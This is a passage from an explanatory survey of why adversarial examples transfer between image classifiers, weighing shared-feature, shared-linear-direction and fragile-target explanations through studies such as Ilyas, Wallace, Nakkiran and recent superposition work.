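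A nearest-neighbour classifier would probably fail to learn from the shifted-label set. Changing a stored image by 0.5 changes its distance from any new image by at most 0.5, so the classifier would find much the same neighbours as before and return their shifted labels. If so, the fragile patterns that a network can learn would have almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is consistent with its resistance to adversarial examples made on networks.

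### Links between learning and transfer

To connect these patterns to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the shifted-label images and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the shifted-label images were also fooled more often. The relationship held when the researchers counted only examples that the target network assigned to the attack's intended class, so this experiment does test step 4.

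With only five architectures, the relationship could easily depend on one or two of them. All five were deep networks, so the result supports shared features among networks but doesn't show that logistic regression, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the same features.

Wallace argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the adversarial changes aren't needed for this kind of learning. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 network for only two passes through CIFAR-10 and collected the 18,768 training images that it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with their wrong labels, was 49.7% accurate on ordinary test images. In another test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91.04% of MNIST digits correctly. Wallace concludes that a model's mistakes contain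 enough information for another model to partly copy it.

In their reply to Wallace, Ilyas and colleagues say that this copying is what they mean by learning the same features. If a model calls a horse on grass a frog because the image is green, a new model trained on that mistake can learn to associate green with frogs.

They also point out that linear models are easier to copy than deep networks. A linear classifier with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, so roughly that many consistently labelled random points are enough to recover it. For two classes of CIFAR-10 images, that is 3,073 points, fewer than the classes' combined 10,000 training images. If experimenters made the shifted-label set on one linear model and trained another on it, the second might succeed only because it had recovered the first one's weights.

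### Adversarial examples that only one network gets wrong

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain almost nothing another network can learn. The attack on a source ResNet-18 minimises the sum of the source's loss for a chosen wrong class and the average loss of ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks for the correct class. It therefore favours changes that fool the source while the other ten networks still classify the image correctly.

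Nakkiran tested these examples on a new ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, then repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The table gives percentages. A transfer counts only if the new network chooses the class that the attack aimed at:

| Attack | Budget | Success on the source | Transfer | Trained on the examples: correct labels | Trained on the examples: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
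| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

A network can have weaknesses that others of the same design don't share, and an attack can find them almost every time. Ordinary PGD tends to find shared weaknesses instead. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and argue that it strengthens their case, because removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn from the adversarial examples.

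The attack removes anything the ten networks have in common, including any shared linear direction, so the result doesn't show what they share. The table also weakens one of Ilyas and colleagues' findings. After training on ordinary L-infinity PGD examples, Nakkiran's network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so a preference for fragile patterns over visible ones depends on the attack and the training settings.

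Nakkiran also describes a network that is fragile even though the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A ResNet-18 trained to fit almost every label, including the wrong ones, switched its answer on nearly all test images when pixels were changed by 0.01. A suitable linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9, so the network's adversarial examples at 0.01 could not transfer to it.

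### Same mistakes and different mistakes

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) sorted the target's answers into the same three groups as the table for the softmax classifier and the RBF network. They found that a fooled target usually made the same mistake as the source, but different mistakes occurred even between similar models, regardless of how much the input was changed.

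They attribute both results to non-robust features, which two models can share but use differently. Suppose a change adds 3 units of a pattern associated with dogs and 2 units of one associated with frogs. A model that gives the patterns equal weight will predict "dog". A model that gives the frog pattern twice as much weight as the dog pattern will score "frog" 4 and "dog" 3, so it will predict "frog". Two models that predict different wrong labels may therefore still share features, although identical wrong labels would be stronger evidence that they do.

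The shared-features explanation is harder to refute because it can account for different learners giving an adversarial example either the same wrong label or different wrong labels. To remain testable, it has to predict how often the labels will agree, or which features cause a disagreement.

Attacks aimed at a particular class give a somewhat clearer test of whether different learners make the same mistake. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples*, examples meant to cause any error transferred much better between ImageNet networks than examples aimed at a chosen class. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because causing one particular error is harder than causing any error.

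### Whether the shared patterns are fragile

Some experiments suggest that robust features are more widely shared than fragile ones, which would contradict the emphasis on fragile patterns in step 1. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples made on robust networks fooled ordinary networks of other designs more often than examples made on ordinary networks did. This advantage shrank when the source network was trained with larger perturbations. Awad and colleagues likewise attribute good transfer from adversarially trained networks to their use of meaningful parts of the image rather than local texture or background. However, robustness did not reliably predict transfer in the comparison of 68 CIFAR-10 networks, so the pattern may not be general.

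The usefulness of fragile (non-robust) features may also depend on how a model learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared four training methods, including self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. Robust features were about as useful as natural ones with all four. Non-robust features taken from networks trained on labels were largely useless to the self-supervised models, so the study calls them shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

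That finding doesn't settle the question for classical learners. Logistic regression, SVMs and trees also train on labels, so training also rewards them for using any pattern that predicts those labels. But if fragile patterns stop being useful when only the training objective changes, we can't assume they remain useful when the whole learning method changes.

### Superposition

Two recent studies look inside the network for the cause of its vulnerability to adversarial examples. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, it has to store some of them along directions that aren't perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others.

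In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attack slightly activates many unrelated features, and that the side effects add up to a large error. In their experiments on small artificial models, those with more superposition were more vulnerable. They suggest that networks can learn from the mislabelled images because the changes are combinations of useful features. They did not measure transfer.

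In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured whether different learners make the same mistake on an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be recalculated after every change to the input, so examples whose correct class has changed are excluded. The network has to pass its information through fewer hidden units than there are classes, for example two units for seven classes.

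How often adversarial examples transferred between training runs depended on the data. When the inputs were independent, each run arranged the classes differently inside the network, and 5% of the examples transferred. When evidence for pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often occurred together, nearly every run learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The networks all had the same design and task, so sharing these does not guarantee transfer.

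Superposition may help explain transfer between networks, but this account doesn't readily extend to classical learners. The main version of Stevinson and colleagues' network has only linear layers, so it is a linear classifier with a bottleneck. When they removed the bottleneck, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because the network's label changed only when the correct answer did. Ordinary logistic regression has no such bottleneck, so on this task it should resist the examples that fool the compressed network, and transfer from a network to logistic regression needs some additional cause.

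### Three explanations and their predictions

Transfer between learning methods has three main explanations. The learners may share features, they may share a linear direction, or the target may be so fragile that almost any change of that size breaks it. A linear direction is itself a simple kind of feature, so the first two overlap. They come apart when the useful pattern is not linear, as in the XOR data, and they make different predictions about reusing one change on many images:

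| Explanation | The target's wrong label | The same change added to other images | A random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Usually the source's wrong label | May fail, because the pattern can depend on the image | Few errors |
| Shared linear direction | The label that a linear classifier would give | Pushes them in the same direction | Few errors |
| Fragile target | Depends on the target, not on the attack's aim | Many errors | Many errors, with similar wrong labels |

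The softmax classifier's 84.6% agreement with the maxout network fits either of the first two explanations. Class-mean shifts harm several kinds of model, which also fits either one, but this result favours an explanation based on a linear direction because the shifts use no source model.

There is some evidence against a purely linear explanation of transfer between deep networks. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many images. If networks mainly shared a fixed linear direction, such changes should transfer especially well. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that they transferred much less well than changes made for individual images. The study tested only changes that had fooled the source network, and counted a transfer as successful only if the target network chose the class that the attack had aimed at.

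Many errors by trees and forests are most likely due to fragility, because these models can fail under any change that crosses their thresholds. The intrusion-detection forest is an extreme case, since it probably labelled almost every altered connection as harmless. Fragility could also explain the differing wrong labels behind the majority vote in the 2016 grid, if the tree was often the model that disagreed.

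A fragile target may happen to favour the same wrong label as the source, so agreement on that label does not rule out fragility. A stricter test would alter the same image towards two different classes. Suppose an experimenter uses a network to alter 1,000 images of 3s, once towards 8 and once towards 5. If a tree answers 8 for 60% of the images aimed at 8 and 55% of those aimed at 5, most of its 8s have nothing to do with the aim. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the tree is responding to something specific in the network's changes. The test needs no gradient from the target, so it would work equally well for trees, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers.
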